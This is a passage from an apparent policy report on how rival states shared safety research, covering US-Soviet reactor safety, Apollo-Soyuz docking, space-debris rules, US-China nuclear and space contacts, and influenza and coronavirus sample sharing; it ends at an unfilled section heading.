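Some of this cooperation concerned disruptions, in which a tokamak suddenly stops confining its plasma. The plasma then dumps its energy into the walls and can damage the machine. In 2019 a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained the same kind of warning algorithm on records from DIII-D, EAST and a third tokamak. After tuning, it caught some 80 to 90% of disruptions on each machine, but the most useful warning signs differed markedly between them. Although each side could run the same method, the group could not assume that a warning learned on one machine would hold on another.

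Probably none of the bilateral programme survives in 2026. Fusion energy is on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, so the narrower science agreement of 2024 probably leaves it out. The Chinese state broadcaster's survey of cooperation in May 2026 mentioned no joint fusion experiment.

### The 1988 reactor-safety memorandum

The agreement most relevant to sharing safety research between rivals followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. American and Soviet experts met soon afterwards, and in March 1987 a team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, toured Soviet plants, including the undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. Soviet officials were not eager for a formal agreement. The NRC also met strong opposition from the American military, and one officer stood on a chair at a meeting to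 denounce the talks, according to the NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*. Reagan and Gorbachev called for an agreement in December 1987, and the two sides signed a memorandum on 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident.

The memorandum set up a joint committee and ten working groups, and an eleventh followed in 1990. The groups covered regulation and inspection, plant design, ageing reactor vessels, fire, upgrades to older plants, severe accidents, the effects of Chernobyl on health and the environment, operating experience, diagnostic equipment, corroded pipes and day-to-day plant management. In *Status of US-USSR Nuclear Safety Cooperation*, Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners the record of the committee's October 1990 meeting, which describes the groups' work to date and their plans. NRC staff also placed records of the cooperation, including documents from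 the Soviet side, in the Commission's public reading room.

The memorandum clearly succeeded in getting the two countries to exchange information. Inspectors from each country spent weeks in the other's plants. Specialists compared accident precursors (small faults that could have led to something worse) and studied the root causes of plant events. Laboratories in both countries worked in parallel to analyse blood samples from Chernobyl victims.

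The group on reactor vessels went furthest towards a shared evaluation method. The steel vessel around a reactor core grows brittle as neutrons strike it, and a brittle vessel can crack if cold emergency water hits it while it is under pressure. In 1990 the group agreed to swap specimens of American and Soviet vessel steel. Each country would irradiate the other's samples in its own reactors and test them, and the two would compare results. If they disagreed about the same steel, the cause had to be the irradiation or the testing. The group also planned blind tests of the models that predict how cold water mixes with hot inside the vessel. Each side would calculate the outcome of the other's experiments from the set-up alone, and they would exchange results at the next annual meeting. This made it difficult to tune a model to a known answer.

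American engineers also wanted the exchange. Soviet plants restored brittle reactor vessels by annealing them, or heating the steel until it recovered some of its toughness, and the NRC wanted to check its computer models against a real case. Taylor's record includes a plan for an American team to watch the annealing of a reactor at Novovoronezh and a request for temperature and stress measurements. The Soviet side received data on an American plant, H.B. Robinson, to use in its calculations of how vessels leak or rupture.

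The other common tool was computer codes that calculate how a reactor behaves when cooling fails or the core melts. In 1990 the Soviet Union joined an international NRC programme for checking such codes. It received the main American codes for modelling the flow of heat and water, and in return agreed to test them against experimental data and report the results. A separate three-year arrangement with the Kurchatov Institute covered severe accidents. The NRC promised to share its codes, including MELCOR, which models core meltdowns, and the institute promised its own, including one that models molten fuel eating into concrete. Neither side could pass the other's codes to third countries without consent, and neither guaranteed that its codes would work for the other's reactor types.

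The bargain over the heat and water codes was well designed because each side gained by sharing. American codes had been built around American reactors, and Soviet tests could show where they went wrong. *Joint severe accident studies under US-USSR JCCCNRS*, written by Kurchatov researchers with a stake in continued funding, presents the severe-accident group as an example of mutually beneficial cooperation.

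Other parts of the programme worked less well. A Soviet official appointed to correct the problems wrote in a letter held by the NRC that cooperation had not developed effectively in some areas, particularly the groups on Chernobyl's effects and on plant upgrades. According to the October 1990 record, the two sides had postponed a project to calibrate their methods of measuring radioactive contamination against each other, and were still trying to work out its logistics and financing. This project was the programme's clearest attempt to agree on a measurement, and the recorded obstacles were practical. Hotel bills also caused trouble, because Moscow's official hotels demanded hard currency.

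Much of the October 1990 record consists of plans, and the Soviet Union dissolved fourteen months later. The reactor-vessel and severe-accident groups continued, with Ukraine as a third party. The three governments cut back the other groups, partly because the Lisbon Initiative, an American aid programme for Soviet-designed reactors, had taken over some of their work. NRC (1997) reported that research with Russian institutes, including tests on hydrogen combustion and data from steel samples kept inside reactor vessels, had improved its codes, enlarged its databases and made Russian specialists familiar with American analytical tools.

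By then, however, the NRC was advising former communist countries on how to set up regulators and meet Western standards, and Russia was more a recipient of help than a rival. The memorandum therefore worked between two real competitors for less than four years, during a thaw that both leaders wanted. It shows that rivals can quickly build common tests for a shared danger when their leaders support it. It is weak evidence on whether such work could survive a decade of hostility. The 1978 attempt ended soon after the invasion of Afghanistan, which suggests that it might not.

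### American help for China's nuclear regulator

In reactor safety, the United States mostly taught China. American experts began helping China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator nearly from scratch in 1981, as Yanliang Pan recounts in The Foreign Service Journal. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the NRC and American national laboratories, and many returned to senior posts and put American practices into effect. This training passes on tacit knowledge, such as how an inspector decides which faults matter, and tends to lead to shared methods.

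The sale of an American reactor later gave the two countries the same design to evaluate. In 2006 the US government endorsed the sale of Westinghouse's AP1000 and its technology to China, which became the first country to build one. The American project at Vogtle in Georgia, where two units were finished by 2024, then drew on China's experience of licensing and building the reactor. Regulators from both countries also compared their reviews of the design in a multinational programme.

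Observers disagree about how well China's nuclear regulator turned out. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who took part in much of the cooperation, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the cooperation gave China a modern regulatory system. Ford, the American assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, described Chinese regulators in a 2019 speech, *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, as overwhelmed by the industry's growth and closer to construction managers than safety overseers. Hecker was defending the cooperation and Ford was defending new export restrictions, and neither offers data on inspections or incidents that would settle the question. Both could be partly right, since a regulator can learn sound methods and still lack the staff or standing to apply them.

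Ford's main criticism was that civil nuclear cooperation had strengthened a rival. He argued that Chinese state companies had acquired foreign reactor technology through trade and theft, and that Chinese policy deliberately steers civilian technology towards military uses, including reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers. American prosecutors had charged Chinese military hackers in 2014 with breaking into Westinghouse, and in 2016 they indicted the state company China General Nuclear for conspiring to obtain American know-how. The United States sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China in October 2018.

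Pan replies that American technology entered China's reactors through formal collaboration with American companies and national laboratories, "not through theft", though he acknowledges the criminal cases and the risk of military diversion. He accepts much of the critics' premise, writing that China "has benefited immensely", but says the United States also gained from export sales, safer Chinese plants and China's acceptance of nonproliferation rules. Hecker rejects the related belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly by stealing American secrets. He and Pan are working on a joint history of civilian cooperation, so their accounts are not independent.

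It is still disputed whether the safety help could have been given without the industrial help. Much of it probably could have been, since regulatory training began 25 years before the AP1000 sale, and the thefts Ford describes involved reactor designs and business plans, which inspectors do not need. Safety help is harder to separate when it involves software. Ford said that Chinese naval engineers were using Western civil nuclear codes to design military reactors, but did not specify whether any of these were safety codes. A program that predicts how a reactor core overheats is as useful to a submarine reactor designer as to a regulator. The 1990 arrangement with the Kurchatov Institute restricted who could receive such codes, but relied on the receiving institution to ensure they were used properly.

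## What have space agreements done for safety?

Sharing safety work without sharing capability is harder in spaceflight than in nuclear power. Rockets that launch crews are closely related to ballistic missiles, and a spacecraft that can dock with another can also approach one to damage it. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless chose crewed flight for a joint project. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space agreement that committed both countries to compatible docking systems. According to a fact sheet in the Ford Library, the aim was to allow future spacecraft of both nations to dock with and rescue each other. An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz tested the system in orbit in July 1975.

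### One docking system, two sets of engineers

The United States and the Soviet Union already had docking systems in which a probe on one spacecraft went into a socket on the other. According to Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, adapting these systems would have required the Soviet side to reveal sensitive designs without knowing that the Americans would do the same. The engineers instead designed a new mechanism with two matching halves, so that either ship could play the active part in docking.

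*The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the Apollo-Soyuz project, describes how American and Soviet engineers worked on a docking mechanism. In November 1971, NASA engineer Caldwell Johnson took a film and a description of a working American mechanism to Moscow. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the lead Soviet docking engineer, had been developing a variation on the same idea. In both versions, guides on a ring steered the two ships together, latches caught them, and shock absorbers softened the impact.

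The American and Soviet engineers disagreed about how many guides and absorbers to use because their parts failed in different ways. The Americans used hydraulic absorbers, which were most likely to fail by leaking and collapsing on impact, so they wanted eight absorbers and four guides. The Soviet absorbers were electromechanical and more likely to jam, so Syromyatnikov wanted fewer of them and only three guides. They started from the Soviet design, because the Soviets had already invested money and hardware in theirs and the Americans had not, and took the capture latches from the American version. The teams then fixed the shapes and dimensions of the parts that had to fit together, and Ezell and Ezell report that each country could build the absorbers as it liked.

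In a joint review in October 1972, the two technical directors, Glynn Lunney of NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, identified three faults in the agreed design. A spring meant to push the ships apart could prevent docking if it failed to compress. The main latches might release by accident. Crews needed to know both whether each latch had closed and whether the seals were compressed, but the American indicators showed only the first and the Soviet indicators only the second, as Ezell and Ezell describe.

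The two teams then tested the hardware together for fourteen weeks in 1973 and again in Houston from July to September 1974, when they checked that the joined mechanisms could withstand the greatest loads expected in docking. These tests were a fully shared evaluation method, since both sides watched the same hardware being measured against the same limits.

The two sides also had to make their cabins compatible. Apollo flew with pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, and Soyuz with nearly ordinary air at full pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked decompression sickness, in which nitrogen dissolved in the blood forms bubbles. The usual precaution is to breathe pure oxygen for some hours first. Apollo's cabin could not hold much more pressure, and Soviet fire rules did not allow more than 40% oxygen in Soyuz. At the October 1972 meeting, the Soviet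 side offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of sea level while the ships were docked. Crews would adjust to the remaining difference in the docking module, an airlock between the ships. To reach this compromise, each side had to tell the other its cabin's limits, and Ezell and Ezell report that the Americans learned only then that Soyuz had never carried pressurised gas for emergencies.

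### What the safety reviews covered

The engineers wrote joint safety reports on hazards such as fire, loss of pressure, stray radio commands and accidental release of the latches. *NASA Astronauts on Soyuz* (NASA, 2010) describes these and the reports that American engineers wrote alone about Soyuz systems the joint ones did not cover in detail. One American report covered the small explosive charges that Soyuz used to separate its parts. Soyuz charges were guaranteed not to fire if they received less than 1.5 milliwatts of power, compared with 1 watt for Apollo charges, so Apollo's radios might have set one off. Analysis, and tests that exposed a full-size Soyuz mock-up to radio power, showed that the radios would not.

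This safety information was necessary, but it also revealed a weakness, because knowing how little radio power the charges could tolerate would help anyone who wanted to disable a Soyuz. The two governments therefore limited the exchange to the mission. NASA staff had to show that they needed each piece of information for the joint flight, and Soviet engineers needed their managers' approval before sharing anything. The joint reports covered only the hazards of meeting, docking, moving between the ships and undocking. The exchange left out the launch rockets.

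NASA found that it got more information when it shared its own first. Its engineers would describe Apollo's electrical system, for example, and then ask about the Soyuz equivalent. Sometimes the Soviets refused American data because accepting it would have obliged them to give the same detail in return. The rule of equal exchange made both sides feel safer, but it also kept them from sharing some useful information.

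Soviet engineers had doubts about American hardware too. They worried that exhaust from Apollo's thrusters might hit Soyuz if the astronauts forgot to switch them off after capture. NASA had to address the concern, even though its own engineers thought the risk was slight.

### What each side disclosed about its failures

NASA had published its investigation of the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts, so it had little left to reveal about its worst accident. The Soviet Union had published almost nothing about its own. In June 1971 the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 died returning to Earth. Robert Gilruth, the director of NASA's centre in Houston, asked whether the same fault could affect Apollo, which was about to fly again. Boris Petrov, who led the Soviet side of the talks, replied that it was a specific defect that could not be related to Apollo. His reply, which Ezell and Ezell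 quote, gave Gilruth no way to check this.

In October 1973, Bushuyev gave the Americans the full explanation. Twelve explosive charges, which should have fired in sequence to separate two modules, had gone off together. The shock opened a valve at a height of 168 kilometres, and the cabin lost its air. Bushuyev also described how investigators had re-enacted the failure and how designers had changed the valve. American specialists found that his account agreed with the flight data the Soviet side supplied. According to Ezell and Ezell, Bushuyev's team apparently had to persuade many people at home that the Americans needed the details. The fault posed no danger while the ships were docked, so the mission did not strictly require the disclosure, but it was valuable because it gave each side reason to believe the other's reports.

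At the same meeting, George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, asked about two other spacecraft that Western newspapers had called failures. Petrov said that nobody had planned to send a crew to the first, the space station Salyut 2, and that the second, Cosmos 557, had nothing to do with human spaceflight. A later NASA history of the Soviet stations lists both as space stations that failed in orbit. Salyut 2 belonged to Almaz, a military programme. The Soviets were therefore open about a fault in the vehicle that would meet Apollo, but not about a military project and an embarrassing failure that the Americans had no need to know about.

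A launch failure in April 1975, three months before the joint flight, strained the rule excluding rockets from the exchange. A Soyuz rocket's stages failed to separate properly, and the two cosmonauts landed in deep snow after experiencing almost 14 times normal gravity. Bushuyev told Lunney by telephone that the rocket was an older version than the one assigned to the mission, according to a government note in the Ford Library. He later explained that the newer version had different relays and wiring. His account was prompt and reassuring, but American engineers had not studied the rocket and had little to check his account against.

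NASA's independent safety panel likewise had no first-hand data on Soyuz as a whole, so it relied on the judgement of the Americans who had worked with Soviet engineers and on the spacecraft's long flight record. Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security, so before the panel questioned Bushuyev in February 1975, an interpreter explained that its members did not work for American intelligence. Ezell and Ezell report that the panel judged the crew's safety in the joint phases essentially equal to that of earlier American flights in Earth orbit. William Proxmire, a Democratic senator who had asked NASA to reconsider the mission, could fairly have objected that this conclusion depended on trust.

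Secrecy also clashed with NASA's habit of publishing. The Soviet side offered advance notice of Soyuz 16, a rehearsal flight in December 1974, if NASA kept the date from the press. Lunney replied that NASA would rather have no information than information it could not release. Soviet controllers instead telephoned after the launch and gave the spacecraft's position and speed so that American stations could track it.

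Apollo-Soyuz passes both tests, though only for one mission. The agreement behind it lapsed in 1982, but the personal contacts and some of the hardware lasted longer. In the 1990s, Russian engineers adapted Syromyatnikov's mechanism so that the Space Shuttle could dock with the Mir station, and NASA and its Russian partners compared their engineering standards in detail.

### From two-way talks to common rules on debris

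Debris gives rivals a stronger reason to cooperate than a joint flight does, because a fragment in orbit threatens every satellite that crosses its path. In November 1986 part of a European Ariane rocket exploded in orbit and left 492 pieces large enough to catalogue. According to Johnson's *Origin of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee*, NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) began regular meetings the next year. Washington and Moscow also signed a new space agreement in 1987. In 1989 an American government report recommended talks with other countries that launched satellites, and by the end of that year NASA had set up separate working groups with the Soviet Union and Japan.

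NASA's specialists were soon attending three similar series of meetings. Partly to save time and travel costs, they combined the talks with ESA and Japan, and Russia joined in April 1993. That October in Moscow, the four agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee. China's space agency joined in 1995, and the committee now includes the main space rivals.

The committee divided its technical work among groups on measurement, the debris environment, testing and shielding, and mitigation, which means creating less debris. Its members have organised joint campaigns to observe untracked objects, written a manual on shielding, and set up a network for exchanging data on satellites that are about to fall to Earth uncontrolled. This work goes beyond exchanging reports, because agencies that measure the same objects can check whether their instruments agree.

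In 2002 the committee published guidelines that later became the basis of a United Nations version. Under the guidelines, operators should release as little debris as possible, empty leftover fuel and batteries so that old rockets do not explode, and avoid deliberate destruction that leaves long-lived fragments. Satellites in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, should come down within 25 years of finishing their work. The guidelines are voluntary, but each state can check from the ground whether others follow them.

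Computer models let the agencies estimate how much such rules would help. Liou's *Effectiveness of Satellite Postmission Disposal* describes a NASA study that reproduced the launches and break-ups recorded from 1957 to 2011 and then simulated the next 200 years. The model treats a collision as catastrophic when the impact energy exceeds 40 joules per gram of the object struck. A 0.8-kilogram fragment closing at 10 kilometres per second is enough to destroy a one-tonne satellite. Because collisions happen by chance, Liou's team ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the results.

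If half of all operators followed the 25-year rule, the growth in debris fell by about half. Even with 95% following it, the number of objects in low orbit rose by more than 50% in 200 years, with 26 catastrophic collisions on average. The study assumed that new spacecraft never exploded and that launches continued at the 2004–2011 rate. That rate now looks far too low, because operators have since launched thousands of satellites for internet services.

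In 2013 the committee went beyond one agency's model and came closer to a shared method. It published a comparison in which six agencies ran their own models from a common starting point, and all found that debris would keep growing. The six included NASA and ESA but not the Russian or Chinese agencies, so the comparison is better evidence of agreement among partners than among rivals. The rivals agree on the rules and on the catalogue of objects that anyone can use to check a prediction.

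China broke with those rules in January 2007, when it fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites about 860 kilometres up. The test produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, the largest debris cloud on record, at a height where fragments can stay in orbit for decades or longer. China had belonged to the committee for more than eleven years, but the civil space agency that represented it there had no power to stop a military test. The United States also shot down a satellite in 2008, though low enough that the debris soon fell, and Russia created more than 1,500 trackable pieces when it destroyed one in 2021. The guidelines seem to work best at preventing events that no government wants, such as accidental explosions, and to fail when an armed force wants to test a weapon.

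### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since April 2011, when Frank Wolf, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, put the Wolf Amendment into a spending act. Congress has repeated it in later spending acts. The amendment bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on any bilateral programme, agreement or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorises it. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites.

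Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies to Congress, 30 days in advance and after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or data that bears on national or economic security. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

The ban applies to bilateral work, so NASA can still serve with China's space agency on the debris committee. It does not apply to the American military, which tracks objects in orbit and sends collision warnings to satellite operators, including Chinese ones. NASA staff have sometimes read the ban more broadly than its author, Wolf, did. In 2013 they turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference, then reversed the decision after Wolf objected that the law did not cover individuals. Similar caution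 followed the China Initiative, and it can block contact that the law permits.

### Safety notices under a near-ban

China's first Mars orbiter, Tianwen-1, arrived in February 2021, joining several American spacecraft already in orbit. From January to March, NASA and the China National Space Administration held working-level talks to prevent collisions. Click2Houston's *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021), an Associated Press report, quotes NASA's acting administrator, Steve Jurczyk, as saying that China had provided orbital and other data so the two sides could analyse the risk. Jurczyk also described the exception that allows such exchanges when NASA certifies to Congress that it has safeguards for its information. NASA was exchanging the same kind of data with ESA, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to the South China Morning Post.

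The exchange was easy to approve because a spacecraft's position and velocity show where it is going but reveal almost nothing about how it was built. NASA also needed the data. Radars on Earth can track satellites orbiting Earth but not those orbiting Mars, so a spacecraft's operator is by far the best source.

In orbit, by contrast, each country can track the other's satellites itself. Operators most need to know each other's plans, because if two satellites are on course to pass dangerously close and both move, they may move into each other's path. For years, NASA would write to its Chinese counterpart when it planned to steer around a Chinese satellite and ask it not to move the satellite. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said that NASA often received no reply, and that in one case the Chinese satellite moved anyway, luckily without harm.

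On 1 October 2025, China's space agency initiated a collision-avoidance exchange with NASA for the first time. It told NASA that two of their satellites were due to pass close to each other, asked NASA not to move its satellite, and said it would move its own. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports that Drew announced this at a congress in Sydney the next day. Others at the congress also found China more willing to coordinate, but could not tell whether it had changed its policy or simply had more to lose now that it was launching large constellations of its own. The warnings would be useful in either case. Meanwhile, China has left a growing number of rocket stages in orbits where they will stay for more than 25 years.

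Such a notice is the most basic form of information exchange, and without a shared method it works only while both sides judge danger the same way. In late 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites, which the American company SpaceX operates, had come dangerously close to its space station. The American government replied that the approaches had not met its criteria for an emergency, and that China had never contacted it about them. The Space Review asked how close a satellite would have to come to meet those criteria. A SpaceX vice president said the company checked for approaches to the Chinese station and gave the results to the State Department, but did not know what happened to them next.

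The certification rule suits planned exchanges, such as the one over Mars, better than these warnings. Operators usually learn of a close approach only days ahead, too late to give 30 days' notice, though NASA could seek approval for a standing channel. Companies have the simpler problem of not knowing whom to contact. An Amazon manager estimated that about 1,500 working satellites crossed the orbits Amazon's would use, and that it had contact details for only half of them. At the same session, a manager from the Chinese company GalaxySpace said he knew whom to call about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations.

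### Did the ban protect American technology?

Supporters of the ban argue that China's space programme is secretive, has military backing, and would use cooperation to acquire American technology. House Republicans said their 2026 spending bill for NASA and other agencies took a firm stand against Chinese theft of American technology, according to Space Foundation's *U.S. House Appropriations Committee Full Committee Markup*. The argument is reasonable for joint hardware. During Apollo-Soyuz, each side saw the other's latches, guides and cabin systems, and three years of joint work probably passed on tacit knowledge too. But nobody has shown how much technology the ban has kept from China, and the ban does nothing to prevent hacking or theft from private companies.

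Critics answer that exclusion only pushed China to build for itself what it might otherwise have shared, such as the space station it has kept permanently crewed since 2022. The dates make it hard to attribute this to the Wolf Amendment. China approved a crewed programme with a space station as its goal in 1992, and it launched its first small laboratory, Tiangong-1, five months after the ban began, too soon for the ban to have caused it. China was already outside the International Space Station partnership by then, so the 2011 law mostly confirmed a longer exclusion, which may well have strengthened the case in Beijing for self-reliance.

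The ban's harm to safety is easier to identify. NASA concluded from its work with Russian engineers that trust grew when the same specialists kept meeting, and that replacing them was counterproductive. The ban makes it very difficult for NASA's engineers to keep meeting the same Chinese specialists. NASA can still obtain orbital data or a warning, but it has no Chinese counterpart to ask about the cause of a valve failure, as it had in Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director of Apollo-Soyuz.

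## What have genomics and disease agreements done for safety?

NASA could trade orbital data with China because a spacecraft's position reveals almost nothing about its design. In disease research, safety information is seldom so easy to separate from information with commercial or military uses. Laboratories need a sample of a new influenza virus to find out whether existing vaccines will work, but the same sample is the starting material for a new commercial vaccine, and a careless or hostile laboratory could turn it into something more dangerous.

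Technicians test a new strain by mixing it with antibodies from animals infected with earlier strains. If the antibodies bind poorly, the virus has changed enough to need a new vaccine. Laboratories then put the genes for the strain's two surface proteins into a harmless, fast-growing virus and send the result to manufacturers. A laboratory can build these genes from a published genetic sequence without a sample of the virus, but the sequence predicts antibody binding less reliably than a test on the sample.

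Human genetic data similarly has both safety and commercial uses. A database that links people's genes to their illnesses helps doctors predict who will react badly to a drug, and it helps companies develop new drugs. Governments also fear that a rival could use the data to identify individuals.

### Building an influenza network

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Chinese National Influenza Center first discussed monitoring flu viruses together in 1978, and in 1989 they signed agreements under which the Americans paid for training and the sharing of specimens. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked for one of the two agencies, recount this history in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*. NIAID, the American infectious-disease institute, lists two other health agreements between the countries, one from 1983 on basic biomedical science and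 one from 2002 on HIV/AIDS.

SARS, a coronavirus that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, led both governments to do more. The two influenza agencies signed a larger agreement in 2004. In the autumn of 2005 the health ministers signed a memorandum of understanding on emerging infections, with SARS and influenza as its priorities. The American health department announced ministers' meetings every two years, a committee of senior officials and a programme office inside China's disease-control agency (HHS 2005). Work began in September 2006. The programme's *Newsletter No. 1* (China-US Collaborative Program on Emerging and Re-emerging Infectious Diseases 2007) lists eight projects with the CDC, including bird flu surveillance, training for outbreak investigators and laboratory safety. It also includes the exchange of "technical experts and materials" in the programme's scope, as an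 aim rather than a duty.

China's influenza surveillance network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals in 2000 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals in 2014. Between 2006 and 2014, the number of specimens it processed rose from 38,039 to 455,180, and the number of viruses it isolated rose from 3,565 to 28,685. Over ten years the Chinese centre sequenced the full genomes of 4,039 viruses. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the results when it recommends which strains each season's vaccine should contain.

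China paid for most of this expansion, including about $46 million in 2009 alone, so the American contribution is hard to isolate. The CDC mainly supplied training and help with quality, which affect whether the two sides measure in the same way. Each year from 2008, the Chinese centre tested its network's laboratories on detecting viral genes and marked the tests itself. The share of laboratories with entirely correct results fell from 87% to 80% when the exercise grew from 31 laboratories to 367, then rose to 96% by 2014. The centre itself has scored 100% since 2007 on WHO's separate annual quality test for national laboratories. In 2010 WHO made it a collaborating centre for influenza, a status the CDC also holds.

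Information went both ways. When a new H1N1 virus began to spread in 2009, the CDC gave its genetic sequence to the Chinese centre, which quickly developed test kits and sent them to laboratories across China and to 13 other countries. The Americans also taught reverse genetics, a technique for building a live virus from its genes. Laboratories need it to make vaccine strains quickly, but scientists can also use it to alter a virus and see what makes it more dangerous. The partnership therefore passed on this capability along with the safety work, and neither government seems to have objected at the time.

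### The dispute over H7N9 samples

H7N9 is a bird flu virus that first infected people in China in early 2013. The Chinese centre reported the first case to WHO on 31 March, within a week of receiving the specimen, and sent viruses to qualified laboratories around the world that year. It also worked with WHO, the CDC and others to adapt the antibody test for the new virus. An international team that visited in April said it was critical to keep sharing information and viruses, according to WHO's *International H7N9 assessment team completes mission to China*.

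H7N9 came back each winter. Its fifth epidemic was the largest, with 759 human infections and 281 deaths reported between October 2016 and August 2017. Uyeki, Katz and colleagues at the CDC noted that H7N9 ranked highest for pandemic risk of all the influenza viruses the agency had assessed. American laboratories wanted new samples because the virus had changed, and the vaccine strains made from the 2013 samples matched it less well.

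In August 2018 the New York Times article *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner 2018) cited US federal health officials who said that China had held back H7N9 samples for more than a year despite persistent requests, although such exchanges had mostly been routine. Within days, *US has received five H7N9 viruses from China since May this year* (Shan and Wang 2018), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted a WHO statement that the US CDC had received five H7N9 viruses from China since May. WHO added that China had kept uploading H7N9 sequences to a public database and had shared 52 influenza viruses with pandemic potential since 2006. A source at China's disease-control agency told the newspaper, "We have always shared viruses," and said the shipment took place in July.

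These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The mid-2018 shipment could have followed a gap of a year or more, and the figure of 52 viruses in twelve years could hide such a gap. But the American officials spoke as if nothing had arrived by late August, which WHO contradicts, unless they meant particular strains. The evidence supports a long delay in a dangerous period better than an outright refusal. The Chinese reply also stressed sequences, which China could release without giving up control of the virus.

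No rule required China to share virus samples. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework under which companies that use the samples promise vaccines, money or other benefits in return. The health-policy scholars Thomas Bollyky and David Fidler pointed out that the framework makes sharing easier but does not require it, and worried that sharing rises during a crisis and tapers off afterwards, according to KFF's summary of their article, *International Community Should Strengthen Global Mechanism For Virus Sample Sharing*.

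Most of the exchange between the two influenza centres ran through WHO's network, and the United States left WHO in January 2026. The two agencies could still send each other viruses directly, but they would have to settle the terms themselves.

### What ended in Wuhan, and who ended it

Critics of the science agreement also complain, according to the Congressional Research Service, that China cut off access in 2019 to American-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Audit records complicate this account.

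The money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how bat coronaviruses might infect people. Between 2014 and 2019 EcoHealth passed $598,611 to the institute. EcoHealth staff met the Wuhan scientists in person at least 20 times up to December 2019 and told auditors they kept up calls and emails until April 2020, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The contact stopped when NIH terminated the grant that month under pressure from the Trump administration, The Intercept (2023) reported. The inspector general found that NIH had not followed federal rules when it terminated the grant. NIH later reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it.

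The Chinese side did stop cooperating, but its clearest refusal came after November 2021, when NIH asked for the institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files covering two years of experiments. EcoHealth's contract gave it the right to inspect these records, but the institute did not respond, and EcoHealth could not force it to. NIH ended the institute's share of the grant in August 2022, and the next year the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

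One important safety finding from the Wuhan work was delayed after it had left China. NIH had attached a condition to the grant because the work might produce a virus that grew much better than its parent. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of research described an experiment that NIH later judged should have been reported immediately. The report was due in September 2019, but NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it that August. EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and disagrees with NIH's reading of the result. Whoever is right, the failure was between an American agency and an American grant-holder.

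The Wuhan Institute of Virology's main database of samples and viral sequences went offline on 12 September 2019, according to *Investigation into Wuhan Institute of Virology Pathogen Databases* (2021), a working paper that treats the closure as a possible clue to the pandemic's origin. Yuan Zhiming, who runs the institute's high-security laboratory, blamed a large number of cyberattacks, according to CGTN's *COVID-19 origins* (2021). He also said such data was usually opened once scientists had published papers on it. The institute has named no date for restoring access, and outsiders cannot check whether cyberattacks were the reason for the closure.

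The United States was withdrawing people in the same months. According to *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020), the CDC's staff in China dropped from 47 in March 2019 to 14 in December. The programme for spotting new outbreaks had four American staff in 2017 and none by the end of 2019, partly because emergency money from the Ebola epidemic had run out. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency left in July 2019, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2020). A warning system that depends on personal contact cannot work once the staff have left. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, thought that people in such posts might have brought earlier warning of Covid-19, though nobody can know whether they would have.

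Scientists in Shanghai published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Chinese authorities released their own a day later. Developers began designing vaccines from the sequence within days, without waiting for a sample of the virus. The sequence may be the most valuable safety information China has ever given the world, although Chinese laboratories had held it for more than a week before publication.

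China's government maintains that it shared everything. The National Health Commission's *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025) cites the genome, timely reports to WHO and the international missions that China invited, and accuses Washington of politicising the search for the origin. WHO's panel on the origins of new pathogens disagreed two months later. WHO (2025) reported that China had provided none of what the panel had requested: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information on biosafety in the city's laboratories. The National Health Commission replied that the panel's report contained "false information based on subjective speculation", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025).

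China has not answered WHO's specific list item by item, so the claim of sharing "without reservation" is hard to accept. The gaps do not show that a laboratory caused the pandemic, though, and the same panel judged that the available evidence favours transmission from animals to people. A government could refuse to share such records because they are damaging, or because it expects its rival to use them against it whatever they contain.

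### Laws that keep genetic data at home

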